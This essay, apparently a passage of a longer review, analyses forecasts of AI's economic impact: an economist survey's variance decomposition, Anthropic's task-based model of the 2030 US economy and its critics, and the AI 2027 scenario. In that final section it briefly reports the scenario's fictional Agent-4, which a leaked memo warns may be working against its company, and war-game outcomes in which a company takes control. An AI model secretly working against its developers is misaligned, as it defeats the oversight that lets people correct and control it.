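The researchers also split up the variance of the forecasts to find out whether economists disagree more about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the mean is 2% and the variance is 1.

When there are several branches, the total variance has two parts:

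Total variance = average variance within branches + variance of the branch means

Learning which branch has come true would remove most of the forecaster's uncertainty if the second part is large, but little of it if the second part is small.

The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, the square roots of variances.

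| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

Counting both equally, the chance of rapid progress is 25%. Mean growth in the rapid branch is 7.6%, which is closer to A's figure because A supplies four fifths of the probability of that branch. Mean growth otherwise is 2.24%, and the overall mean is 3.58%. The variance between branches is then:

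0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)² = 5.39

For this pair, the variance within branches is only 0.66, so whether AI progress is rapid accounts for the other 89% of the total variance.

The economists' real forecasts are nearly the reverse. Only 5% of the variance in their forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 lies between branches. Each part can be split again, into the uncertainty that individual economists feel and the disagreement among them:

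| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about growth within a branch | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a branch | 16.1% |
| Individual uncertainty about which branch will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the branches are | 0.3% |

Most of the variance therefore comes from each economist's own uncertainty about recessions, wars and policy changes, which could affect growth in any scenario. Economists disagree far more about growth at a given level of AI capability (16.1% of the variance) than about which level is likely (0.3%). The gap is even wider for labour force participation in 2050, at 39.7% and 0.2%.

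This contradicts Tom Cunningham, who in 2025 reviewed forecasts of AI and growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

A weakness in the method favours the institute's conclusion. The researchers asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the rapid branch and the unconditional forecast, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as a single branch. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore doesn't count as disagreement about capability, even though the economists' probabilities for slow progress varied widely.

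A rough calculation suggests this does not change the result. If we use the median forecast for each branch in place of its mean, the variance between rapid progress and the other two scenarios combined is 5.1% of the total, which matches the published figure. Separating slow from moderate progress raises that share to about 8.5%.

The quartiles lead to the same conclusion without the need to calculate variances. A sceptic who assigns probabilities of 60%, 33% and 7% to slow, moderate and rapid progress should expect growth of about 2.3%, using the median forecast for each scenario. An optimist who assigns 17%, 63% and 20% should expect about 2.6%. But the middle half of the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario alone runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range more than four times as wide as the gap between the sceptic and the optimist.

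Even so, Cunningham may be right about arguments between economists and the most optimistic technologists. Disagreement over the probabilities matters little when people expect similar growth in each branch, because its contribution to the variance depends on the square of the gap in expected growth. That gap is about 1 percentage point for the economists and 5.4 points for the two invented forecasters, so the same disagreement about probabilities would add about 30 times as much variance with the larger gap. AI experts in the survey showed the same pattern as economists, but the researchers accept that their sample may not include the industry's most extreme views.

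"What capable AI would do to the economy" also combines adoption with the effects of adoption. An economist who forecasts low growth in the rapid branch may think that firms will hardly use AI, or that they will use it heavily and gain little. The variance analysis cannot separate these beliefs. Economists also seem to imagine quite different versions of the rapid branch. In that branch, about 23% of them forecast growth of at least 5% a year by 2030, and this group's median forecast for participation in 2050 is 46.6%, compared with 58% for the rest.

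### Conditional forecasts and causes

Subtracting economists' forecasts under slow AI progress from their forecasts under rapid progress can give a badly wrong estimate of AI's effect if something else affects both AI progress and the economy.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that electricity becomes cheap and plentiful. If it does, growth is 3.5% and the chance of rapid AI progress is 40%, because data centres are cheaper to run. If it does not, growth is 2.0% and the chance of rapid progress is 10%. Suppose also that AI has no effect on growth at all. Expected growth in the two cases is then:

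- With rapid progress: (0.5 × 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 2.0) / 0.25 = 3.2%
- Without it: (0.5 × 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.75 = 2.6%

Both conditional forecasts are correct. Rapid AI progress is good evidence of higher growth because it is a sign of cheap electricity. But a government that subsidised AI research without changing the power supply would not raise growth.

The survey's estimate of about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 comes from comparing the slow and rapid scenarios. The economists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Applied to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million, which the researchers round down. In a footnote, they say that the two scenarios probably differ in other ways and that the gap is not a cleanly identified effect of AI.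 In the abstract, they say only that the losses are "attributable to AI".

The researchers described six policies and asked economists what each would change if the United States adopted it on its own. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist thought paying for displaced workers to retrain would raise labor force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. This estimate could be wrong, but it addresses the causal question a minister would ask.

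### Branches that never happen

If the economists' probabilities are right, there is an 86% chance that rapid progress won't happen and nobody will be able to score their forecasts for it. They are also least certain about these forecasts. For GDP growth in 2050, the median economist's 80% range in the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7%. Accurate forecasts in the slow scenario would be little evidence of an economist's judgement in the rapid one, because forecasting a familiar economy is a different skill.

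The survey also gave respondents no financial reason to be accurate. The researchers instead offered $500 prizes for the best written explanations, which they could judge straight away. This is understandable for forecasts that run to 2050, but a persuasive explanation can accompany a poor forecast.

A scenario may also come only partly true. Each one combines research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics, which could advance at very different speeds. In 2030, AI might outperform every freelance programmer while household robots still need help with a dishwasher. The imagined panel might call that moderate progress as a compromise, even though the world would not resemble the moderate scenario. Forecasts for that scenario would then be scored against conditions the economists had not been asked to consider.

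The researchers think uneven progress explains little of the disagreement they found. In their written explanations, economists who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

### The software markers in December 2026

In software, AI has already moved past the slow scenario, in which it can do about half of the freelance jobs that take 8 hours. The survey quoted METR's estimate that AI completes software tasks of 137 minutes half the time, which is also the OECD's starting point. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) puts the figure for public models at up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks.

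The moderate scenario requires AI to complete almost all jobs of up to five days, or about 40 working hours. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 3.6 months, which would take it from 27 to 40 hours in about two months. But "almost all" is a much stricter standard than 50%. METR's tasks also have answers that can be checked, whereas a freelancer's client may be vague or change the brief halfway through. On this evidence, AI's ability in software is now between the slow and moderate scenarios, four years before the date they describe.

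METR published its 12-hour estimate in February 2026, while the survey was still open. Economists who gave slow progress a high chance may have expected robots and scientific research to hold back the overall result, or thought real freelance work was much harder than METR's tasks. Some may not have known how quickly the models had improved.

### How far to adjust the weights

Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

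Todd counts himself among the forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. His verdict supports his own earlier case, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. It also covers only one short period, in which most forecasters may have missed the same developments. At least one well-known forecast, the scenario AI 2027, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%.

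Todd's results are a good reason to move some probability from slow progress to the other two scenarios. Adopting the probabilities of the more accurate groups would change little, since AI experts gave rapid progress 16% and superforecasters gave it 13%. In February 2026, the median economist on the institute's other expert panel, which is surveyed monthly, had already given rapid progress 20%. The figure in the main survey was 10%, although the panels contained different people.

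A much larger change in the weights would still raise the growth forecast only modestly. If the weights on slow, moderate and rapid progress became 10%, 50% and 40%, the economists' median forecasts for each scenario would imply average GDP growth to 2030 of 2.8%, up from 2.5%. The figure for 2050 would rise from 2.6% to 3.0%. Anyone who thinks AI will transform the economy therefore has to dispute the conditional forecasts as well as the weights.

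Todd's scoring provides little evidence about the economists' forecasts, because most of it concerns capability. One item is closer to adoption. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. Customers are paying for AI sooner than the superforecasters expected. But $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of US GDP, and much of it comes from other countries, so it is weak evidence against the economists' growth forecasts.

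### Choosing better conditions

Forecasts varied little between branches, which suggests that AI capability in 2030 was not a very informative condition for forecasting growth. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed another method, *conditional trees*, for finding more informative conditions. Forecasters start with a distant outcome and ask experts which earlier events would most change the experts' minds about it. Each event becomes a fork in the tree, and the forecasters can then ask what would matter most after each result.

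The forecast must differ a lot between a fork's branches, as FutureSearch's guide advises, but both branches must also be reasonably likely. Suppose an economist gives a 20% chance that labour force participation will be below 57% in 2040, and is considering two questions that will have answers by 2028:

| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
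| Can AI do almost all five-day software jobs? | 80% | 21% | 16% | 1.6 points |
| Does AI do a tenth of clerical work without a person? | 25% | 44% | 12% | 12 points |

The average change for the first question is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points, and for the second it is 0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 8 = 12. The question about clerical work is far more useful to this economist, even though the answer is probably no. The variance between branches is a similar measure that squares the changes before averaging them.

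The method could show where a confined branch belongs. The economists' survey branches only on capability. A second fork could divide the rapid branch by whether AI does a tenth of clerical work without a person by 2032. On the "no" side, AI would outperform every clerical worker at no greater cost but still get little of their work. Comparing forecasts on the two sides would also help separate beliefs about adoption from beliefs about its effects, which the variance analysis could not do.

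Each additional split between scenarios makes each path less likely. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, and little clerical automation then has a 30% chance, the chance of both is about 4%, and forecasts for that path will almost certainly never be scored. Forecasters could learn much sooner from an adoption question that is shared by every path and has an answer due in a year or two.

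## Anthropic's model of the US economy in 2030

The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey used judgement to estimate economic growth from a given level of AI capability. An economic model uses equations for this step, so readers can see which assumption produced each part of the result. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes such a model. In its three scenarios for January 2030, the US economy is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% larger than it would have been without AI.

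### One formula, two answers

Models of this type divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly:

Productivity gain = share of tasks done with AI × average cost saving on them

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this formula in 2024 to argue that the gain would be very small. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, last updated in November 2026, lists his inputs. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP, and AI is worth using for 23% of those, which comes to 4.6%. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years. (AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* puts Acemoglu's forecast at 0.71%, which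 these inputs do not produce.)

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth giving to AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of total cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
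| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The gap comes from several inputs combined. Aghion and Bunel are at most three times as optimistic on any one row, but the formula multiplies the rows together.

Only the second row deals with adoption. If Acemoglu had used 50% there and changed nothing else, his forecast would have been 1.4%. Both forecasts assume that AI will be adopted for any task it can do more cheaply. By that test, a hospital that could save money with AI would use it, even if an insurer would not pay for the result.

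### The inputs to Anthropic's model

Korinek and colleagues start from the same formula and add investment, research and unemployment. Five inputs describe AI in each scenario. The table gives their values for 2030, with the cost saving calculated from the model's productivity gain per task.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, as a share of all tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
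| Adoption: how often AI is used for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model weights each task by the wages employers paid for it in 2024. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30% depending on the scenario. AI affects only *cognitive* occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. No scenario includes advanced robots.

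The model assumes a path for AI adoption. All three scenarios start with adoption at 10% in mid-2026. A Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because firms that use AI do so for few tasks and only some of the time. They also chose the 2030 values and joined each to the starting point with a logistic curve. Firms in the model do not decide whether to adopt AI, so cheaper AI, higher wages or a new law would not change the curve unless the user redrew it.

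The first row is supposed to represent capability, but its starting value of 14% measures use, counting tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at work. The 2030 values are based on ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Some of the rise from 14% to 50% in the extreme scenario may therefore come from the change in measure. The paper calls the 14% conservative, partly because it gives only half weight to tasks that people do with AI's help.

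The model can also give the same results for weak AI that firms use a lot and powerful AI that they hardly use, because capability and adoption affect the results only through their product. If the other inputs are equal, AI that can do 50% of tasks and does 8% of them has the same effect as AI that can do 20% and does 20% of them. But this makes it easy to model high capability with low adoption, the combination missing from the British government's scenarios. If adoption stays at 10% and every other input takes its value from the extreme scenario, the simple formula gives a productivity gain of 2.4% by 2030 instead of 14.4%.

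### From cheaper tasks to a larger economy

The simple formula is accurate only for small changes. For larger ones, the model needs to specify how tasks combine into total output:

Y = [ Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and ωᵢ is that task's share of spending before AI. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means not easily, and the formula then simplifies to:

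Y = 1 / Σ (ωᵢ² / yᵢ)

Suppose an economy has only two tasks, design and building, each with half of the spending and half of the workers. The output of each task is 0.5, so Y is 1. If AI doubles the output of design, Y rises to 1 / (0.25/1 + 0.25/0.5), or 1.33. Even unlimited design would raise Y only to 2, because the number of builders hasn't changed. If all the designers then became builders, Y would reach 4. In this model, much of the benefit of automation depends on workers moving to the tasks that AI cannot do.

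Investment adds more to GDP than productivity does. In the substantial scenario, productivity is 3.1% above the path without AI, but GDP is 8.3% above it. Automated tasks need computers and other equipment, so the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Weighted by capital's share of income, this extra capital adds about five percentage points to GDP, and higher unemployment takes away about half a point.

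That result depends on how much investment a higher return attracts. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows by 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price. They admit that this is more than five years of ordinary saving would supply, but argue that investors around the world can finance data centres, which take only a year or two to build. If capital grew by only 1% for each 1% rise, GDP in the substantial scenario would be 6.4% higher than without AI, instead of 8.3% higher. The average wage would be 1.6% lower than without AI, instead of 2.1% higher.

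### Research and unemployment

In this model, AI adds little to growth through scientific research. The share of GDP spent on research in any given year is the same with or without AI, so AI increases research spending only in proportion to GDP. If AI makes GDP 5% larger, research spending is also 5% larger, which might raise productivity growth from 1.00% to 1.05% a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

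Korinek and colleagues call these effects a likely lower bound. Their model leaves out the possibility that research improves AI itself, which would let AI automate more research. A user who expects AI to improve itself has to enter larger cost savings by hand.

In the model, when AI takes over cognitive tasks, some cognitive workers lose their jobs and have to look for work in other occupations, where they are at a disadvantage. In normal times, a cognitive worker's search for a non-cognitive job counts for 17% as much as the search of someone already in that group. This figure is based on how often unemployed Americans switched between the two groups from 2010 to 2019. The substantial scenario lowers it to 8% and the extreme scenario to 4%, on the assumption that switching is harder when many people try at once.

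The model's division of workers into two groups is very rough. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, suggests that displaced programmers might become electricians or nurses. But the model classifies healthcare practitioners as cognitive workers, so registered nurses are in the same group as programmers.

The model's unemployment forecast also depends on how quickly wages fall. The model assumes that cognitive workers' wages move halfway to their market-clearing level each year, though economists have no agreed figure for this. In the extreme scenario, this leaves 17.9% of cognitive workers unemployed and the others earning 11.5% less than they would have without AI. If wages adjusted immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, 24% would be unemployed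 and pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI.

### The three scenarios

These are the main results for January 2030:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
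| Average wage compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their 45.2% share of an economy 32.4% larger equals about 60% of the economy without AI. Capital owners receive practically all of the extra income. Electricians and other workers outside the cognitive occupations gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

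The growth rates cover only the final year, and nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the rates look higher than they would over a longer period. From 2025 to 2029, growth averages between 3.5% and 4% a year in the substantial scenario, only slightly more than the 3.3% that the median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected with rapid AI progress. In the extreme scenario, it averages between 7% and 8%.

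Like the British officials and the OECD, Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios.

### What American adults expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI. The questions covered the model's inputs rather than its results: which of eight tasks AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs.

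The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, which ranged from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. People would use it for 40% of what it could do, it would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately on each person's answers. The median result was a GDP 8.6% above the path without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. (The figures in Anthropic's guide are slightly higher, at 10% and around 5%.)

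The pollsters did not ask about GDP, so Americans did not themselves predict 8.6%. The result also comes from only 3,259 people, because the pollsters randomly asked some respondents about 2027 instead of 2030, and many others were unsure about at least one question.

The conversion from tasks to capability is the weakest step. Each of the eight tasks counts as an equal share of 95% of all cognitive work, so a respondent who thinks AI will be able to write emails adds as much to the total as one who expects a Nobel-level discovery. Employed respondents also estimated how much of their working time would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they could by 2030. Among cognitive workers, the median answer was 27%, while their answers about the eight tasks implied 71%. Using 27% would mean that AI could do about 17% of all tasks in the economy, less than in the modest scenario.

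### Can capability grow without the economy booming?

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are improving very rapidly but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. Even that would be a huge change, because an economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At the rate the extreme scenario reaches, it would grow tenfold in that time.

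They argue that double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold at once. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap, rather than on personal services, land or other things it cannot supply. There must be customers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI must automate research so thoroughly that technology improves explosively.

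The extreme scenario meets some of these conditions by assumption. Its inputs include fast automation, and the model leaves out cyberattacks and recessions in which unemployed workers stop buying things. The scenario does not assume that spending on cheap tasks holds up. With σ at 0.5, a task that becomes 55% cheaper sees its share of total spending fall by about a third. The scenario also reaches 15.4% growth with almost no contribution from faster research, which suggests Moll and Imas are too strict in requiring all five conditions. They could reply that AI is unlikely to more than double productivity in 30% of all tasks by 2030 unless it has first sped up AI research. Korinek and colleagues partly concede this by describing the gains from self-improving AI as already included in that productivity assumption.

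The extreme scenario is also better evidence for a short burst of growth than for a lasting boom. Soon after 2030, AI starts to run out of new cognitive tasks to take on. The share of tasks done with AI rises by about 13 percentage points in 2029, but would rise by only 5 in 2032 if the adoption curves continued. Growth could stay high only if AI kept getting much better at tasks it already did, or if robots began to do physical work.

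Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They could lose in the extreme scenario, but only if its peak growth rate lasted long enough to show up in a full year's figures. They would still win if growth were 8%, which is far above their baseline.

Other economists think the model is too cautious. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses a different model, in which growth exceeds 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, about the same share as in the extreme scenario. Some economists who reviewed Anthropic's model also thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Calculations from similar starting points can give very different answers, so 30% automation would not necessarily lead to Anthropic's figure of 15.4%.

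The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle objects to the whole approach in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She argues that such studies cover how much more an economy could supply but seldom what people will want. Successful technologies become cheap and then take up little of the economy. Electricity generation is only about 2% of British GDP, although hardly any business could operate without it. The model already includes part of this argument, since spending in it moves away from whatever AI makes cheap. It does not include the new needs that Coyle thinks will drive growth, and it cannot predict whether people will pay more for work by humans.

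### Competence and coordination

Task models also assume that a firm's organisation stays the same. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, points out that they therefore cannot explain why firms that adopt AI are removing layers of management. In Anthropic's model, AI takes over one contract review or one tax return at a time. These are point solutions. The model does not include firms reorganising their work around AI, the equivalent of moving the machines in a factory. It also leaves out the productivity J-curve.

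*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, focuses on organisation. It distinguishes *competence*, or skill at tasks, from *coordination*, the ability to work well with others as a firm grows. AI may surpass humans in one long before the other.

The paper's main example is a firm that needs both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which gives most weight to the weaker skill. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 for both skills would be much more competent than either person alone but less competent than the team. Benchmarks that compare AI with individual people can therefore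 make it look more ready to replace a department than it is.

Output per worker also depends on the number of workers, n, and their average coordination, c:

Output per worker = competence × exp(1.75n / (1 + n)) × (1 + n)^(c − 1)

The exponential term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims. When c is below 1, output per worker is highest at this size:

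Best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

With c at 0.75, the value for the coders and writers, the best firm size for output per worker is six people. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Greater competence raises output at every size but does not change the best size.

The economy may change at two thresholds. When AI becomes more competent than people, firms replace some workers and may get smaller but remain recognisable. When AI's coordination passes 1, huge firms made up mostly of AI agents can suddenly outcompete human ones if their market is large enough. Imas and colleagues think this could happen because copies of one model can share everything they know and pursue the same goal, whereas people forget things, misunderstand each other and have careers to protect.

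They argue that current AI is still poor at coordination, which would explain why it has changed the economy so little. In one set of tests from 2025, systems of several AI agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because agents worked at cross purposes or lost information when they handed work over. In another, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Both results are about a year old, and the agents may have improved considerably since.

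The exact threshold comes from the formula, which the paper calls a little "ad hoc", and nobody has measured c for a real firm. The argument still seriously challenges Anthropic's adoption curve, because a smooth curve based on how AI has spread through existing firms would miss a sudden change caused by new ones. The curve could also be too optimistic if AI became far better at individual tasks but never learned to run a project with many parts.

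### Anthropic's interest in the results

Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits when businesses and investors expect large gains and when governments think they can manage the disruption. These interests bias the results in different directions, so a reader cannot correct for them by lowering every number. The paper also includes a disclaimer that its authors' views are not necessarily Anthropic's.

Publishing the equations and inputs protects well against bias. Having them let the MIT Stone Center put all three scenarios into Acemoglu's formula, which gave 0.72%, 3.24% and 14.4%, close to the paper's own productivity gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. Acemoglu and Moll were among the economists who commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. Anthropic's guide lists criticisms that the company has not yet answered. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would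 shrink at all, some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one was already out of date.

The choice of scenarios is harder to check, because no equation determines it. Readers often take the middle of three scenarios as the most likely, and in the middle one here, the economy grows faster than in any year of the 1990s internet boom. Some inputs also rely on data about Anthropic's customers. For example, the extreme scenario's 90% automation is an extrapolation from the share of Claude use in which people hand over a whole task. That share is about half in the chat product and three quarters when businesses build Claude into their software.

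### Is the modest scenario confined or only slow?

The modest scenario looks like a confined branch in 2030, when AI does 4% of tasks and has little effect on jobs or wages. But the curves in all three scenarios have the same ceilings, with AI eventually able to affect all cognitive work and adoption eventually reaching 100%.

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, but their curves can be extended. In the modest scenario, AI would then do 12% of tasks by about 2034 and 30% by about 2040. It reaches those shares in 2030 in the substantial and extreme scenarios, respectively. The modest scenario is therefore a slower version of the same transition, with the use of AI about ten years behind the extreme scenario. Its economic effects would still be smaller, because the saving on each task never grows. Workers would also have much longer to change jobs.

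A confined version would need a lower ceiling on adoption. With a ceiling of 25%, a logistic curve could still pass through 10% in mid-2026 and 20% in January 2030, so the model's results for 2030 would be practically the same. By 2035, adoption would be just under 25%, compared with 44% on the original curve. A government that retrained workers for the modest scenario would be preparing for further job losses after 2030 that might not happen.

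The forecaster would also have to explain why adoption stopped at 25%. One possible reason is that AI agents coordinate poorly. Firms might give AI separate tasks, such as drafting a contract, but keep people in charge of any work that passes between several workers. This explanation would be wrong if large teams of agents began to complete such work reliably and adoption still stopped at 25%. If adoption rose well above 25% while agents still coordinated poorly, the 25% ceiling would be wrong.

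## AI 2027: one detailed path through AI companies

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to build better ones, which can then do more of the research. This feedback loop, which Anthropic's model leaves out, drives the plot. By December 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's systems are far better than people at every cognitive task.

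Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. He wrote AI 2027 with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. Kokotajlo had also written a five-year AI scenario in 2021. In it, he correctly predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs, but wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda.

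### How the team wrote it

The team wrote the story one period at a time, from the months up to mid-2025 until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, they used separate forecasts of when AI would outperform the best programmers and how quickly it would improve after that. They estimated how long each advance would take human researchers alone, then shortened that time according to how much they expected AI to speed up the research.

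They also ran about 25 war games. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the story because that is the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". In some games, governments let the leading company take control, and a few ended in world war. These varied outcomes are a good reason to treat the later part of the scenario as one possibility among many.

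The story splits in October 2027, after a leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. In one ending OpenBrain races on, and in the other it slows down and people stay in control. Both endings share everything before the memo, including the rapid acceleration of AI research, so neither shows a future in which AI progress stays limited. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), does vary the pace of progress. In some of its scenarios automated research leads to rapid growth in capability, while in others progress levels off and companies build narrower systems for particular uses.

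Kokotajlo's team did not recommend either ending. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". *Introducing Plan A*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a wish list and a positive vision, not another prediction. Planners call this a normative scenario because it starts from a desirable future and works out how to get there. Critics have to argue that the plan would fail if governments tried it, or that a better one exists, because a low probability is not an objection to a normative scenario.

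### The AI company changes first

In *AI 2027*, most organisations adopt AI slowly at first. Customers find the AI agents of 2025 unreliable. By late 2026 AI has disrupted the job market for junior programmers, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow its use at the US Department of Defense.

OpenBrain moves much faster. By January 2027 each of its researchers manages a team of AI agents. In March it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than the company's best engineers. By June most of the staff have nothing useful to add, and the copies have their own divisions and managers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would call this a system solution, since the company has reorganised all its work around AI. OpenBrain has few of the obstacles that factories and hospitals faced, because it makes the technology itself, its product is software, and no insurer or regulator has to approve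 how it does research.

For a few months, the scenario combines very high capability with low adoption, a combination that appears in none of the British government's scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". OpenBrain keeps its best systems for internal use and sells a cheaper version from July 2027.

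In the scenario, the United States and China then help AI to spread by setting up special economic zones, where ordinary regulations do not apply and AI systems can build factories and robots quickly, according to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a summary of a 2025 debate between Lifland and the sceptic Sayash Kapoor. Alexander suggests that the first zones might cover existing car factories and the next ones empty desert. His precedent is Ford's Second World War factory at Willow Run, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligent AI will manage a similar conversion in one year, though Alexander says he is sceptical of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he summarises the result as a mostly automated economy by about 2029.

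Special economic zones are a reasonable way to address one cause of slow diffusion, the need to replace existing systems. New cotton mills in North Carolina adopted electricity sooner than old ones because they had no steam plant to replace. A zone would likewise let companies adopt AI without older systems in place. Zones work better for goods than for services, because a factory can move to a desert but a hospital has to stay near its patients. An AI inside a zone could read an American's chest X-ray, but under today's rules Medicare would not pay until a doctor had also read it.

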